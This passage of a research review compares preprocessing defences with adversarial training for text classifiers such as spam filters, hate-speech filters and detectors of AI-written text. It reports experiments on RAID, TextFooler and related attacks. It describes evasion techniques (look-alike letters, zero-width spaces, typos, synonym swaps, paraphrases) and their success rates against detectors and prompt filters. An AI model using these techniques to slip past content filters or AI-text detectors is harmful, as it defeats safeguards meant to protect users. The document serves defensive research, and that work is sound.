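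When a new trick appears, writing and testing another rule is quicker than retraining the classifier. Bitton and colleagues recommend using both defences, with normalisation for changes to characters and retraining for changes to words and meaning. They limited the program to string manipulation because anything that required understanding words would have taken too much computation.

### Defences against word changes

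When an attacker substitutes a synonym, a normaliser has no obvious change to reverse, since words such as "complimentary" are also common in innocent texts. Jones and colleagues suggest that their encodings could extend to synonyms, which would mean treating "complimentary" and "free" as one word. Other defences try to make the classifier give the original and altered texts the same label in most cases, without first converting them to the same string.

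**Voting over samples.** *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) introduces Sample Shielding, a defence that relies on attack programs changing as few words as they can. It draws 100 random samples from a text, each containing 30% of its words. The classifier labels each sample, and the text gets the majority label.

The method works partly because samples can miss the altered words, as the researchers explain, but also because samples rarely include all of them. Suppose an attacker has changed 5 words in a text of 50. A sample of 15 words avoids all five only 15% of the time, but it contains all five only about 0.1% of the time. Attack programs usually stop as soon as the classifier's verdict changes, so an attack may fail if even one of its changes is missing from the sample.

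Rusert and Srinivasan tested three classifiers on film reviews, business reviews and news articles. The defence reduced the success rate of four attack programs from between 50% and 100% of the texts to between 13% and 36%. The researchers assumed that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries, so the attacker worked on a private copy of the classifier and submitted only the finished text.

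When the attacker's copy also included Sample Shielding, the success rate fell further, to between 0% and 15%. The attacker had tuned the text to one set of random samples, and the website then drew different ones. On the attacker's own copy, without a new draw, the success rate was between 27% and 87%, so most of the protection came from the fresh draw. The test did not account for a spammer who can send the same message many times and get a fresh draw each time.

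**Learned rewriting.** *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* replaces hand-written rules with ATINTER, a language model that rewrites each text before the classifier reads it. To train it, the researchers ran TextFooler, a synonym attack, on the training texts and saved every intermediate version. Writing T for the rewriter, the training had two aims:

- T(x′) = x, so that the rewriter restores the original from any altered version, including a partly altered one;
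- T(x) = x, so that it leaves unattacked texts alone.

A rewriter that met both aims would satisfy the equal-string condition, but it cannot always meet both. A sentence containing "complimentary" could be an original or an altered text, and the two aims require different outputs for it. The rewriter has to guess from the context which kind of text it has.

ATINTER worked better on news articles than on short sentences from film reviews. It lowered TextFooler's evasion rate from 82% to 27% on the news articles and from 95% to 76% on the review sentences. Across five attacks, four of which ATINTER had not trained on, the average evasion rate fell from 53% to 32% for news and from 80% to 71% for reviews. Short texts give less context for guessing the original word, which may explain part of the gap. A larger rewriter also lowered the average evasion rate on the review sentences, from 78% with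 a model of 60 million weights to 54% with one of 3 billion. The attacks in these tests targeted the classifier with ATINTER in place.

**Detecting and repairing.** In *The Best Defense is Attack*, Yang and Li (2023) change a text only after a detector flags it as attacked, which is why they call their method "reactive" perturbation defocusing. They train the detector together with the classifier, on adversarial examples from three attack programs, so the method combines preprocessing with adversarial training.

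When the detector flags a text, the system assumes the classifier's verdict is wrong and runs its own attack program, which swaps words until the verdict changes. It does this three times and uses the verdict on the version whose internal representation in the classifier is most similar to those of the other two. In one example from a film review, an attacker had changed "knows few continental divides" to "screw few continental split", and the system replaced "screw" with "bang". This restored the correct verdict but not the sentence's meaning, although the paper claims to repair semantics.

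On texts that its detector had correctly identified, the method restored the right label in 92% to almost 100% of cases. The highest figures are less impressive than they look because they come from tasks with two labels, where changing a wrong label always corrects it. Detection is the harder step, and the detector's accuracy on attacked texts ranged from 58% to 97% for the three attacks it had trained on. Overall, accuracy on film reviews attacked with TextFooler rose from 16% to 90%, compared with 92% without an attack. The attacks targeted the classifier without the repair step, which makes this an easier test than ATINTER's.

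### Costs in accuracy, time and other languages

The table compares the times and the changes in clean accuracy (in percentage points) that the researchers reported. The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Adversarial examples used to build it | Change on unattacked texts | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust encodings, selective grouping | None | −10.1 | Not given |
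| Adversarial Text Normalizer | None | −0.4 to +0.1 | 13 milliseconds |
| Sample Shielding, sampling words | None | −1.5 to −6.5 | 100 runs of the classifier |
| ATINTER | From one attack | −0.5 to +0.1 | 95 milliseconds |
| Perturbation defocusing | From three attacks | −0.4 to +0.2 | 6 to 8 milliseconds, or 0.6 to 4.6 seconds for a repair |

Sample Shielding can reduce clean accuracy far more on short texts, which Rusert and Srinivasan did not test. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* applied it to review sentences averaging nine words, where a 30% sample contains about three words. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 76.8%. On an inference task with three possible labels, it fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above chance, since dropping a single "not" can reverse the answer. This makes the method a poor choice for text messages and short comments.

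ATINTER takes 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a retrained classifier in the same test, because every text passes through two models. Perturbation defocusing is quick on ordinary texts but takes roughly 100 to 650 times as long when it has to make a repair, so an attacker could slow the system down by sending it many altered texts. The detector in perturbation defocusing also flags about 2% of unattacked texts by mistake, and it is unclear whether the reported accuracy includes the classifications that these false alarms change.

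Rules written for English can damage text in other languages. All three letters of the Russian word for litter, "сор", have Latin look-alikes, so a table that replaces look-alikes with Latin letters would turn it into "cop". Many other Russian words contain only some such letters and would come out in a mixture of alphabets, just as English words do after a look-alike attack. A developer could apply the table only to words that already mix alphabets. This would leave ordinary Russian unchanged, but an attacker could then avoid the conversion by writing "cop" entirely in Cyrillic letters.

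The other steps have similar side effects. Dropping accents makes the French "pêcheur" (fisherman) and "pécheur" (sinner) the same word. Deleting all format characters alters Persian text, because many Persian words contain an invisible character that controls how the letters join. Bitton and colleagues tested only English, as did Creanga and Dinu, so their results do not measure how many extra errors a normaliser would cause in other languages.

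## Which defence does better when both face the same attack?

A fair comparison of adversarial training and preprocessing gives both defences the same classifier, the same texts and an equally capable attacker. Otherwise, a retrained classifier might do worse than a spell-checker simply because its attacker could read the model's weights, while the spell-checker's attacker could only submit texts and see the predicted labels. Experiments from 2018, 2019 and 2026 largely avoid this problem, but the better defence differs between them because they used different attacks.

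### Six attacks on hate-speech filters

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers and attacked each in six ways. Two of the classifiers read text as short runs of characters, while the other five read whole words and treat every word outside their vocabulary as the same "unknown" word. The attacks swapped two letters inside words, replaced letters with digits, split words with a space, deleted all the spaces, or added 10 to 50 unrelated words to the end of the message, taken either from a list of common English words or from the non-hateful training texts. None of the attacks queried the classifier, so they could not adapt to its output.

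For adversarial training, the researchers ran the same program on the training texts and doubled the training set by adding the altered copies. They altered both hateful and ordinary texts, so the alteration alone did not reveal the label. For preprocessing, they tried correcting typos with an off-the-shelf spell-checker and, for the character classifiers only, deleting every space from the training texts and incoming messages.

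The table shows their average F1 scores for the hateful class. Without an attack, the average was 0.62 for the word classifiers and 0.75 for the character classifiers. A dash means the researchers reported no preprocessing defence.

| Attack | Word classifiers: attacked | Adversarial training | Preprocessing | Character classifiers: attacked | Adversarial training | Preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
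| Typos | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Digits for letters | 0.07 | 0.61 | – | 0.60 | 0.74 | – |
| Extra spaces | 0.23 | 0.54 | – | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Spaces deleted | 0.00 | 0.01 | – | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Common words added | 0.32 | 0.59 | – | 0.49 | 0.70 | – |
| Non-hateful words added | 0.25 | 0.53 | – | 0.48 | 0.67 | – |

Adversarial training does slightly better than the spell-checker against typos, but much of its lead comes from one of the seven classifiers, which scored 0.61 with adversarial training and 0.43 with the spell-checker. The spell-checker was ahead by 0.01 on three of the other six. The classifier with the large gap had a small vocabulary and came from a dataset with only 414 hateful tweets, including those set aside for testing. It also associated unknown words with harmless text, so any typo the spell-checker failed to correct probably made a hateful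 tweet look more harmless.

The test also favoured adversarial training. The classifiers were retrained on typos from the same program that attacked them, while the spell-checker was a general tool, and the researchers had designed the typos to be hard for such tools to correct. Given these conditions, a near-tie is a fairly good result for preprocessing.

Deleting every space meets the equal-string condition, because the resulting text is the same whether the attacker added or deleted spaces. Each character classifier therefore scored the same under both attacks (0.74 for one, 0.72 for the other). The remaining loss comes from reading text without spaces. Adversarial training did slightly better when the attacker deleted spaces, but it lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.71 when the attacker added them, although that attack had done no harm before the training.

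Neither defence protected the word classifiers when the attacker deleted the spaces, because the whole comment then became a single unknown word. Adversarial training could only add that word to the vocabulary, which helps only if exactly the same comment appears again. A program that works out where the spaces belong might do better, since human readers can work this out.

Gröndahl and colleagues tested only adversarial training against digits and added words. It worked well against digits because the program always made the same replacements, which they point out a simple rule could reverse. It helped six of the seven classifiers against added words. The seventh, which sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and neither, did worse after retraining. Its score under the attack with non-hateful words fell from 0.45 to 0.30.

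### Typos chosen to do the most damage

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) gave the attacker more power. Instead of making typos at random, their program tries every permitted change to a single character until one changes the classifier's verdict. It may swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, insert one or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard, but it must leave short words and the first and last letters of longer words alone. On film reviews, one such change per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%.

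The preprocessing defence is a word recogniser, a small neural network that reads the misspelt sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Free" and "fere" both become *f*, *e* and one each of *r* and *e* in the middle, so the network gets the same input for both. As long as it recognises the word, the classifier receives the same text either way. Deleting or inserting a letter changes the count, so the recogniser has to rely on the other letters and the surrounding words.

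To train the recogniser, the researchers made random typos in film reviews and had the network predict the original words. Its vocabulary is 10,000 words. For any other word, it can fall back on a second recogniser trained on 54,000 further reviews. Neither network needs reviews labelled as positive or negative, so the developer can use unlabelled text, which is far easier to collect. When the researchers misspelt every eligible word, the two networks together got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.2% for the best free spell-checker they found.

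The table shows BERT's accuracy when the attacker changes one character.

| Defence | Swapped letters | Deleted letter | Inserted letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 69.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 81.1% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training barely helped against swaps, where undefended BERT scored 64.1%. This may be because of the number of possible typos. An eight-letter word allows 5 swaps of neighbouring inner letters, but 182 insertions, since any of 26 letters can go in 7 places. A review with ten such words has about 50 possible swaps and 1,820 possible insertions. The attacker needs only one that works, so the retrained classifier has to withstand all of them. The recogniser instead turns most of them back into the same few words before they reach the classifier.

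This helps to explain why Gröndahl and colleagues found little difference between the two defences. Their attacker made typos at random, and a classifier that handles most typos will do well on random ones. Their spell-checker was also weaker than a recogniser built for film reviews. Their typo program swaps two inner letters, the one change that leaves the recogniser's representation unchanged.

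A more accurate recogniser is not always a better defence. Pruthi and colleagues also measure its "sensitivity", the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of changes available:

sensitivity = average over texts of (distinct outputs / possible alterations)

Suppose an attacker can alter one word of a message in 20 ways. One recogniser restores the word in 17 cases and returns a different wrong word in each of the other 3. It has 4 distinct outputs, so its sensitivity is 4/20, or 0.2. Another restores the word in only 15 cases but returns the neutral word "a" in the other 5, so it has 2 distinct outputs and a sensitivity of 0.1. The second recogniser is less accurate but may be safer, because the attacker has one wrong text to try instead of three. The selective groupings of Jones and colleagues limit the attacker's choices in a similar way.

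### Look-alike letters and invisible characters

The most direct comparison comes from Mady and colleagues, who tested their detector of AI-written text on RAID in August 2026. The detector builds on DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and its normaliser takes much the same steps as the one in the "free holiday" example.

The researchers tried normalising the training texts, the incoming texts, both or neither, each with and without an extra component that gives the classifier 30 statistics about the text, such as sentence length and punctuation. They then submitted the verdicts of all eight detectors to RAID's hidden test, which contains 672,000 texts whose labels they never saw.

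Normalising the training texts removes adversarial training. RAID's training data contain many texts in twelve versions, one original and eleven attacked. Suppose one version has "free" in Latin letters and another has the same word with a Cyrillic "е". Normalisation makes the two versions identical, and the usual removal of duplicates then deletes one. In a sample of 1,892 texts, 1,223 distinct texts remained, a loss of 35.4%. The detector is then trained on the clean copies, without any examples of the attack.

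Mady and colleagues name look-alike letters, zero-width spaces and added whitespace as attacks that disappear in this way. These three of the twelve versions would account for a loss of only 25%. The normaliser probably also undoes RAID's attack that inserts paragraph breaks, since the final detector catches those texts at exactly the same rate as unattacked ones.

Training on the raw RAID texts is therefore a form of adversarial training, while training on the normalised texts involves no adversarial training against these attacks. RAID includes attacked versions of both human-written and AI-written texts, which makes it harder for the detector to treat a Cyrillic letter as proof of AI authorship. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate for the four detectors without the extra statistics.

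| Defence | Training texts | Incoming texts | No attack | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces | All test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Normalised | Raw | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial training | Raw | Raw | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Preprocessing | Normalised | Normalised | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Both | Raw | Normalised | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.6% |

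Without either defence, the detector catches almost none of the attacked texts, partly because look-alike letters break words into fragments. On a matched sample, these letters made DeBERTa's tokenizer produce about four times as many tokens. Adversarial training restores most of the lost detection, but by the formula for converting detection rates, the evasion rate is still at least 12% for look-alike letters and 24% for zero-width spaces. With preprocessing, the detector catches attacked texts exactly as often as unattacked ones, as the equal-string condition implies.

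Adversarial training falls less far behind preprocessing when the threshold allows more false alarms. At 5% false alarms, adversarial training alone catches 96.4% of texts with look-alike letters and 93.7% of those with zero-width spaces, compared with 98.7% for preprocessing alone.

Normalisation alone raises detection of look-alike letters from 11.0% to 95.4%, while adversarial training alone raises it to 85.8%. Using both raises it to 97.0%. These results do not support the conclusion of Mady and colleagues that neither defence is enough alone and that adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement. They count adversarial training first and credit normalisation only with the remaining rise. Adding adversarial training after normalisation adds 1.6 points, but detection of unattacked texts rises by about as much, so this gain may reflect a slightly better detector and not greater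 resistance to the attack.

In ten of RAID's twelve test categories, one of which is unattacked text, normalising the incoming texts changes detection by less than one point for these four detectors. Normalising does little against synonyms, paraphrases, misspellings and several other attacks because the normaliser has no rule that restores the original text. It does have a rule for repeated spaces, but the detectors already handle those without it.

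The experiment is less informative about adversarial training on synonym swaps and paraphrases. These remain distinct texts after normalisation, so all eight detectors had them in their training data, and there is no detector trained without them for comparison.

Mady and colleagues also tested Fast-DetectGPT, which judges a text by how probable its words are under a language model and has no trained classifier for adversarial training to improve. Normalising the input raised its AUROC from 0.683 to 0.873 for look-alike letters and from 0.604 to 0.875 for zero-width spaces. AUROC changed by at most 0.025 in the other ten categories. Normalisation can therefore protect an existing detector of this kind against these two attacks without retraining.

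### How firm the result is

The researchers trained each detector only once. When they trained one configuration three times from different random starting points, its detection rate at 1% false alarms varied by 10.68 points. The 0.7-point difference between adversarial training and preprocessing across all test texts is therefore too small to show which defence is better. When the extra statistics are switched on, the order reverses, with adversarial training at 93.6% and preprocessing at 87.5%. Most of that gap is also present on unattacked texts, so it is weak evidence that adversarial training resists attacks better.

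The extra statistics lowered overall detection at a 1% false-alarm rate in all four combinations. In the fully normalised version, they cut detection of AI-written poetry from 87.9% to 38.1%, perhaps because poems have unusual line lengths and punctuation. A developer who compared the two defences only on that version would have blamed normalisation for poor detection that was largely due to the extra statistics.

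The result for invisible characters and look-alike letters is firmer because the key comparison is within one trained detector. The detector that relied on adversarial training caught 97.2% of unattacked texts and 73.8% of those with zero-width spaces. Different starting points would change both figures, but they do not explain the gap between them. The normalised detectors show no gap because normalisation makes the attacked texts identical to the originals. This holds only for characters that the normaliser covers, and RAID's attacks do not adapt to the defence.

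Mady and colleagues then trained their best configuration, raw training texts with normalised input, on all of RAID's training data, which was about six times as many texts (9.38 million instead of 1.55 million). Detection on the hidden test rose by only 0.55 points, from 96.57% to 97.12%. On MAGE, a separate collection that includes texts from 27 language models, it fell by 3.42 points, from 91.99% to 88.57%.

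The gain is well within the variation between training runs. The loss is larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test texts, though a single extra run cannot rule out an unlucky starting point. A plausible explanation for the loss is that the larger training set had more examples of known attacks but less varied writing, because it consisted entirely of RAID texts while the smaller one mixed several collections.

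In an earlier version of the detector, raising the number of AI-written texts from 1,671 to 3,000 for each combination of attack and subject area added 0.96 points. Neither result gives the number of examples adversarial training needs to match preprocessing. In the sixfold test, the normaliser was already removing the look-alike letters and invisible characters, so more examples of them could improve little.

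### Word substitution

None of these experiments compares the two defences on synonym attacks. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) tests eight ways of training a classifier to resist attacks, but no preprocessing. Three of the eight are forms of adversarial training that alter the embeddings rather than the words. The attacks came from TextFooler, which swaps synonyms, and TextBugger, which also misspells words.

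The table shows some of their results for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on film reviews. Training time is relative to ordinary training.

| Training method | Accuracy without an attack | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 7.8% | 31.5% | 1 |
| Embedding changes: PGD | 94.3% | 8.8% | 34.2% | 6.3 |
| Embedding changes: FreeLB | 95.1% | 6.4% | 36.9% | 2.6 |
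| Embedding changes: TAVAT | 95.2% | 9.2% | 37.4% | 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 94.3% | 11.6% | 44.8% | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 94.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% | 1.1 |

The embedding methods multiply the training time and give almost no protection against TextFooler. Two simpler methods, label smoothing and temperature scaling, do better without adversarial examples. Both aim to make the classifier less overconfident. Label smoothing trains the classifier to give the correct label a probability somewhat below 100%. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a fixed number, here 10, before turning them into probabilities during training.

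The large gain from temperature scaling may overstate the method's robustness. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring how the classifier's probabilities change. A training method that alters those changes could make the search miss synonyms that would still fool the classifier. Wang and Lin argue that the robustness is real, but they measure it with attacks that depend on the probabilities. It would also be useful to test the classifier on adversarial texts made against other classifiers.

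Their own variant, which raises the temperature when the classifier is unsure, reached 48.9% under TextFooler. But with the published settings and two possible labels, the temperature can rise only from 10 to about 10.35. The two methods are therefore almost the same, and the 3-point difference may be due to chance.

Evasion rates allow a rough comparison with preprocessing. TextFooler's evasion rate was between 90% and 93% against the three embedding methods and 52% against temperature scaling. ATINTER, which rewrites incoming texts, reduced it from 95% to 76% on sentences from film reviews. This suggests that rewriting protects better than embedding changes, but the experiments used different classifiers and selections of reviews. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training on real altered texts, which reduced evasion rates to between 11% and 72% in the ToxicTrap experiments on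 toxic comments.

### Which defence suits which attack

The table sets out where the evidence favours one defence.

| Attack | Better defence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Preprocessing | Strong for characters the normaliser covers |
| Look-alike letters | Preprocessing | Fairly strong, with a smaller margin |
| Typos | Preprocessing, if the corrector suits the subject | Moderate: a specialised recogniser won clearly, while a general spell-checker did not |
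| Added or deleted spaces | About equal for character classifiers | Weak: two old classifiers |
| Synonyms | Unclear | No direct comparison here |
| Paraphrases | Probably adversarial training | Indirect: normalisation has almost no effect |
| Added words | Adversarial training | Weak: no preprocessing defence in the test |

Which defence does better depends on whether a program can recover the original text. If it can, preprocessing removes the attack for every classifier that receives the restored text, while adversarial training has to teach each classifier to tolerate every variant. If the altered text could have come from many originals, as a paraphrase could, the classifier has to learn through adversarial training to classify the altered text directly.

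Using both defences against the same character attack adds little to using one, because once one has stopped most of the attacks, the other has few left to stop. In the detectors without the extra statistics, adversarial training alone raised overall detection by 14.3 points and preprocessing alone raised it by 15.0. Together they raised it by 17.1 points, compared with the 29.3 expected if the gains had added up.

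The combination is more useful when the normaliser has gaps. Let *c* be the share of altered texts that it restores completely, and *e* the evasion rate of the classifier on the rest. If the normaliser leaves those texts as they are and they are no harder than the others, then

combined evasion rate = (1 − *c*) × *e*

Suppose a table of look-alike letters restores 90% of the attacked texts. In the RAID experiment, about 88% of attacked texts evaded the detector that had never seen look-alike letters, so about 8.8% would get through with the table in place. Adversarial training lowered the evasion rate to about 12%, which would let only 1.2% through. If the table restored every text, adversarial training would add nothing against this attack. An ordinary normaliser restores almost none of the texts attacked with synonyms, so all the protection has to come from the classifier.

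Combining the defences also improves detection when a detector faces several kinds of attack at once, so Bitton and colleagues recommend using both. To combine them, a developer should train the detector on the raw attacked texts and normalise only the incoming ones. Adding the normaliser to a detector trained this way raised overall detection from 93.8% to 96.6%, and lowered it by at most 0.24 points in the categories where it did not help. By contrast, a detector trained on normalised texts dropped from 94.5% to 79.5% when given raw ones.

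Paraphrases remain the hardest attack in RAID even with both defences, with 89.6% detected compared with 97.0% of unattacked texts. Training on more paraphrases does not always help. In an earlier version of their detector, Mady and colleagues added paraphrases to the training data and trained the model to represent texts of the same class alike. Detection across RAID at 5% false alarms fell from 97.65% to 95.88%. Li and colleagues did far better against paraphrasing with GREATER, which regenerates its examples against the current detector. Mady and colleagues' paraphrases came from a general-purpose language model and were not tailored to the detector.

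## How many adversarial examples does it take to match a preprocessing defence?

Nobody appears to have measured this number directly. A search of papers from 2025 onwards found no study that trains a classifier on increasing numbers of adversarial examples and compares each version with a preprocessing defence against the same attack. Other experiments vary the number of examples, but most leave out preprocessing. They suggest that 100 examples can remove most of the damage from some attacks and hardly any from others.

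### The break-even number

Let *e(n)* be a classifier's evasion rate after adversarial training on *n* examples, and let *p* be its evasion rate when a preprocessing defence cleans the text instead. The break-even number *n\** is the smallest *n* at which adversarial training does at least as well:

n\* = min { n : e(n) ≤ p }

Both rates must come from the same attack on the same texts, with the same false-alarm rate.

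Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a spam filter's evasion rate follows the curve

e(n) = 5% + 55% × 50 / (50 + n)

With no adversarial examples the evasion rate is 60%, and after 50 examples it is 32.5%. It never falls to 5%, however many examples the developer adds, perhaps because some altered spam looks exactly like legitimate mail. If preprocessing brings the rate down to 15%, the second term must fall to 10% to match it. This happens when 50 + n = 275, so the break-even number is 225 examples. If preprocessing brings the rate down to 3%, no number of examples is enough.

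For any curve of this shape that starts at *s*, levels off at *f* and covers half the distance after *k* examples,

n\* = k × (s − p) / (p − f)

as long as *p* lies between *f* and *s*. The illustrative curve gives these values:

| Evasion rate with preprocessing | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| 60% (preprocessing has no effect) | 0 |
| 30% | 60 |
| 20% | 134 |
| 15% | 225 |
| 10% | 500 |
| 6% | 2,700 |
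| 3% | None |

The break-even number rises steeply as *p* approaches the level where the curve flattens, so a small error in *p* can change it a lot. If the 15% came from a test on 200 messages, sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 10% to 20%, and a break-even number from 134 to 500. Results also vary between training runs, by more than 10 points for Mady and colleagues, so *e(n)* should be an average over several runs.

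### Where preprocessing sets the target

When a normaliser has no rule for an attack, *p* equals the undefended evasion rate and the break-even number is zero. When it restores every text exactly, *p* is zero, and adversarial training can match it only by stopping every attack.

The RAID experiment gives a rough lower bound for that second case. About 530,000 of the detector's training texts came from RAID. If Mady and colleagues drew them evenly from its twelve versions, about 44,000 contained look-alike letters and another 44,000 contained zero-width spaces. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the evasion rates were still at least 12% for look-alike letters and 24% for zero-width spaces, compared with zero for normalised input. For this detector and these attacks, the break-even number, if one exists, is probably above 44,000 examples per attack.

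Synonym attacks fall between these extremes, because a preprocessing defence can undo some of the damage. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, compared both kinds of defence on BERT classifiers under TextFooler. DISP looks for altered words and estimates the originals. SAFER averages the classifier's predictions over copies of the text with random synonym swaps. The researchers' own system uses a detector to flag altered texts, then replaces a random quarter of their words with synonyms. The table gives evasion rates calculated from the paper's accuracy figures on three of its four test sets.

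| Defence | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Adversarial training | 60% | 63% | 59% |
| DISP | 49% | 11% | 54% |
| SAFER | 30% | 4% | 33% |
| Detector and random synonyms | 23% | 3% | 18% |

Adversarial training did worse than all three preprocessing defences on every test set. The comparison includes only one adversarially trained classifier per test set, so it does not show whether more examples would have closed the gap.

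It also overstates how well the researchers' own system works. Random synonyms disrupt an attack program that uses the classifier's scores to choose its next change. When the attacker averaged the scores over five random versions, the evasion rate on short reviews rose from 23% to 30%, which is still half the rate for adversarial training. The system also uses adversarial examples, since its detector was trained on output from TextFooler and three other attacks.

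### What counts as one example

Suppose a user reports one spam message with Cyrillic letters in it. The developer generates 1,000 synthetic variants of the message and trains on three copies of each, which makes 3,000 rows from a single attack family. A paper could reasonably give the number of examples as 1, 1,000 or 3,000.

The most useful count depends on whether computing time or observed attacks are scarce. A developer who already has the attack program can make as many variants as computing time allows, so the number of training rows matters most. A developer who has to wait for real attackers needs to know how many attacks they must observe first. A character rule is hard to beat by that count, because the developer can add a look-alike letter to the table after seeing it once.

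Some studies measure retraining in update steps or rounds, which can't be converted into a number of examples because neither is a fixed number of texts. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for language model prompts that retrains on prompts unlike those it knows. It reached its best defence against a new attack after a median of two update steps, compared with four for LlamaGuard, a widely used filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports progress by version. On one new category of misinformation, a filter's score rose from 21.56 to 98.98 over two rounds of retraining.

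Raising the weight α in the training objective, as Liu and colleagues did for their detector of hidden instructions, makes the existing paraphrases count for more of the loss without adding new ones. This has much the same effect as repeating old examples.

### Controlling for extra training data

Retraining on adversarial examples also gives a classifier more data and more training time, which can themselves lower the evasion rate. Suppose a developer retrains a spam filter with 500 altered spam messages, which also contain new offers and wording, and the evasion rate falls from 60% to 20%. To separate the effects, the developer trains a second copy of the filter with the same 500 messages in their original form. If that copy has an evasion rate of 45%, the extra spam and longer training account for 15 of the 40 points and the alterations for the other 25.

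The preprocessing defence should run in front of this second copy. Otherwise adversarial training benefits from additional data as well as from the attack, and the break-even number is too low. The RAID comparison lacks this control, because normalisation left about a third fewer RAID texts to train on.

Extra training examples do not always help. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023). They gave a classifier five examples of a new kind of violation and varied the data they added to those five. The classifier was PaLM, a language model with 62 billion weights, already trained on the other kinds of violation. They kept those weights fixed and trained about 50,000 new ones. The table shows their results for each task, averaged over five held-out rules.

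| Training for the new rule | Moral judgements (F1, out of 100) | Toxic comments (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| Five examples | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| Five examples and 100 random older ones | 24.2 | Not given |
| Five examples and 100 similar older ones | 37.4 | 0.89 |

Adding a hundred rows chosen for their resemblance to the five examples raised the score on moral judgements by 14 points, while adding a hundred random rows barely changed it. Balashankar and colleagues state that no method improved on the original classifier when given only five examples, but their toxicity figures show gains for most methods.

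The task was to recognise a new category, such as threats, rather than to withstand an attacker who disguises a familiar one, but the result is still a reason for caution about small values of *n*. Training on five examples alone worked much worse when the researchers chose five that were very different from one another. A learning curve therefore needs several random draws at each size.

### Recognising an altered text

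Wang, Bao and colleagues did vary *n*, but for a detector of adversarial text. They trained BERT on *n* attacked and *n* ordinary texts to tell the two apart, a task on which guessing scores 50%. The attacks were DeepWordBug, which inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps characters, and TextFooler.

| Attack | Accuracy at the start of the curve | Accuracy within 100 examples | With more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
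| DeepWordBug (characters) | 72.7% | 95.0% | Slow, limited gains |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 67.0% | 74.6% | Marked gains until *n* reaches 4,000 |

Over this stretch the detector's errors fell by 82% on character changes but by only 23% on synonyms. The researchers' explanation is that a misspelled word is usually outside the vocabulary, which is easy to learn to spot. A badly chosen synonym is a real word, so the detector has to notice that it does not suit the sentence.

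This detector labels messages "altered" or "unaltered", whereas a hardened classifier would label them spam or legitimate. An altered message may be either, so the detector's accuracy does not convert into an evasion rate. Still, the curve suggests that about a hundred altered spam messages could be enough to teach a spam filter to treat any misspelling as spam. That shortcut would make the break-even number look misleadingly small.

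### Gaps that close and gaps that stay

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied why models fail on altered text. They took a model trained on an ordinary dataset, trained it further on a few altered examples, and tested it on both ordinary and altered text. If the gap between the two scores closes, the original training data probably lacked variety. If the gap remains, the model itself may be unable to handle the change.

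Most of their tests used natural language inference, with two models older and simpler than BERT. The last row of the table is for models that answer questions about a passage.

| Alteration | Effect of training on a few examples | Score on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "and true is true" to a sentence | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Stayed high |
| Adding "and false is not true" | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Stayed high |
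| Spelling errors | Most of the gap stayed | Unchanged |
| Adding "and true is true" five times to the other sentence | Most of the gap stayed | Unchanged |
| Questions that need arithmetic | 100 examples closed the gap for one model, 750 for the other | Fell substantially |
| Adding a misleading sentence to the passage | 400 examples closed about 60% of the gap | Fell |

The 90% figures are for the stronger of the two inference models, and the 100 examples amount to less than 0.03% of its original training data. In the fourth row, that model had lost only 2.5 points before the added training, so there was little to recover.

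On the break-even curve, the fixed phrases have a small *k* and a low floor, while spelling errors have a floor close to the starting point. No amount of additional training on spelling errors would then match even a mediocre spell-checker. The finding that 100 examples teach a detector to spot character changes is consistent with this, because the detector only has to notice that "ordets" is not a word, while the inference model has to work out that it stands for "orders". Liu, Schwartz and Smith also gave the stronger model access to individual characters, and the gap remained. A word recogniser works out the intended word separately, which fits its large lead over adversarial training in the 2019 typo experiment.

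Some models probably closed the gap by learning patterns peculiar to the test examples. In the arithmetic test, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same label. Three simple rules scored over 80%, so the models had probably learned those rules rather than arithmetic. In the question-answering test, the misleading sentence always came last in the passage. The models had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, which wouldn't help if an attacker put the misleading sentence somewhere else.

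The method also fails when nearly all the altered examples have one label, as in a training set of altered spam, because the model can then score well by always predicting that label. Its accuracy on ordinary texts would reveal the problem, so a break-even number means little without the clean accuracy at the same *n*.

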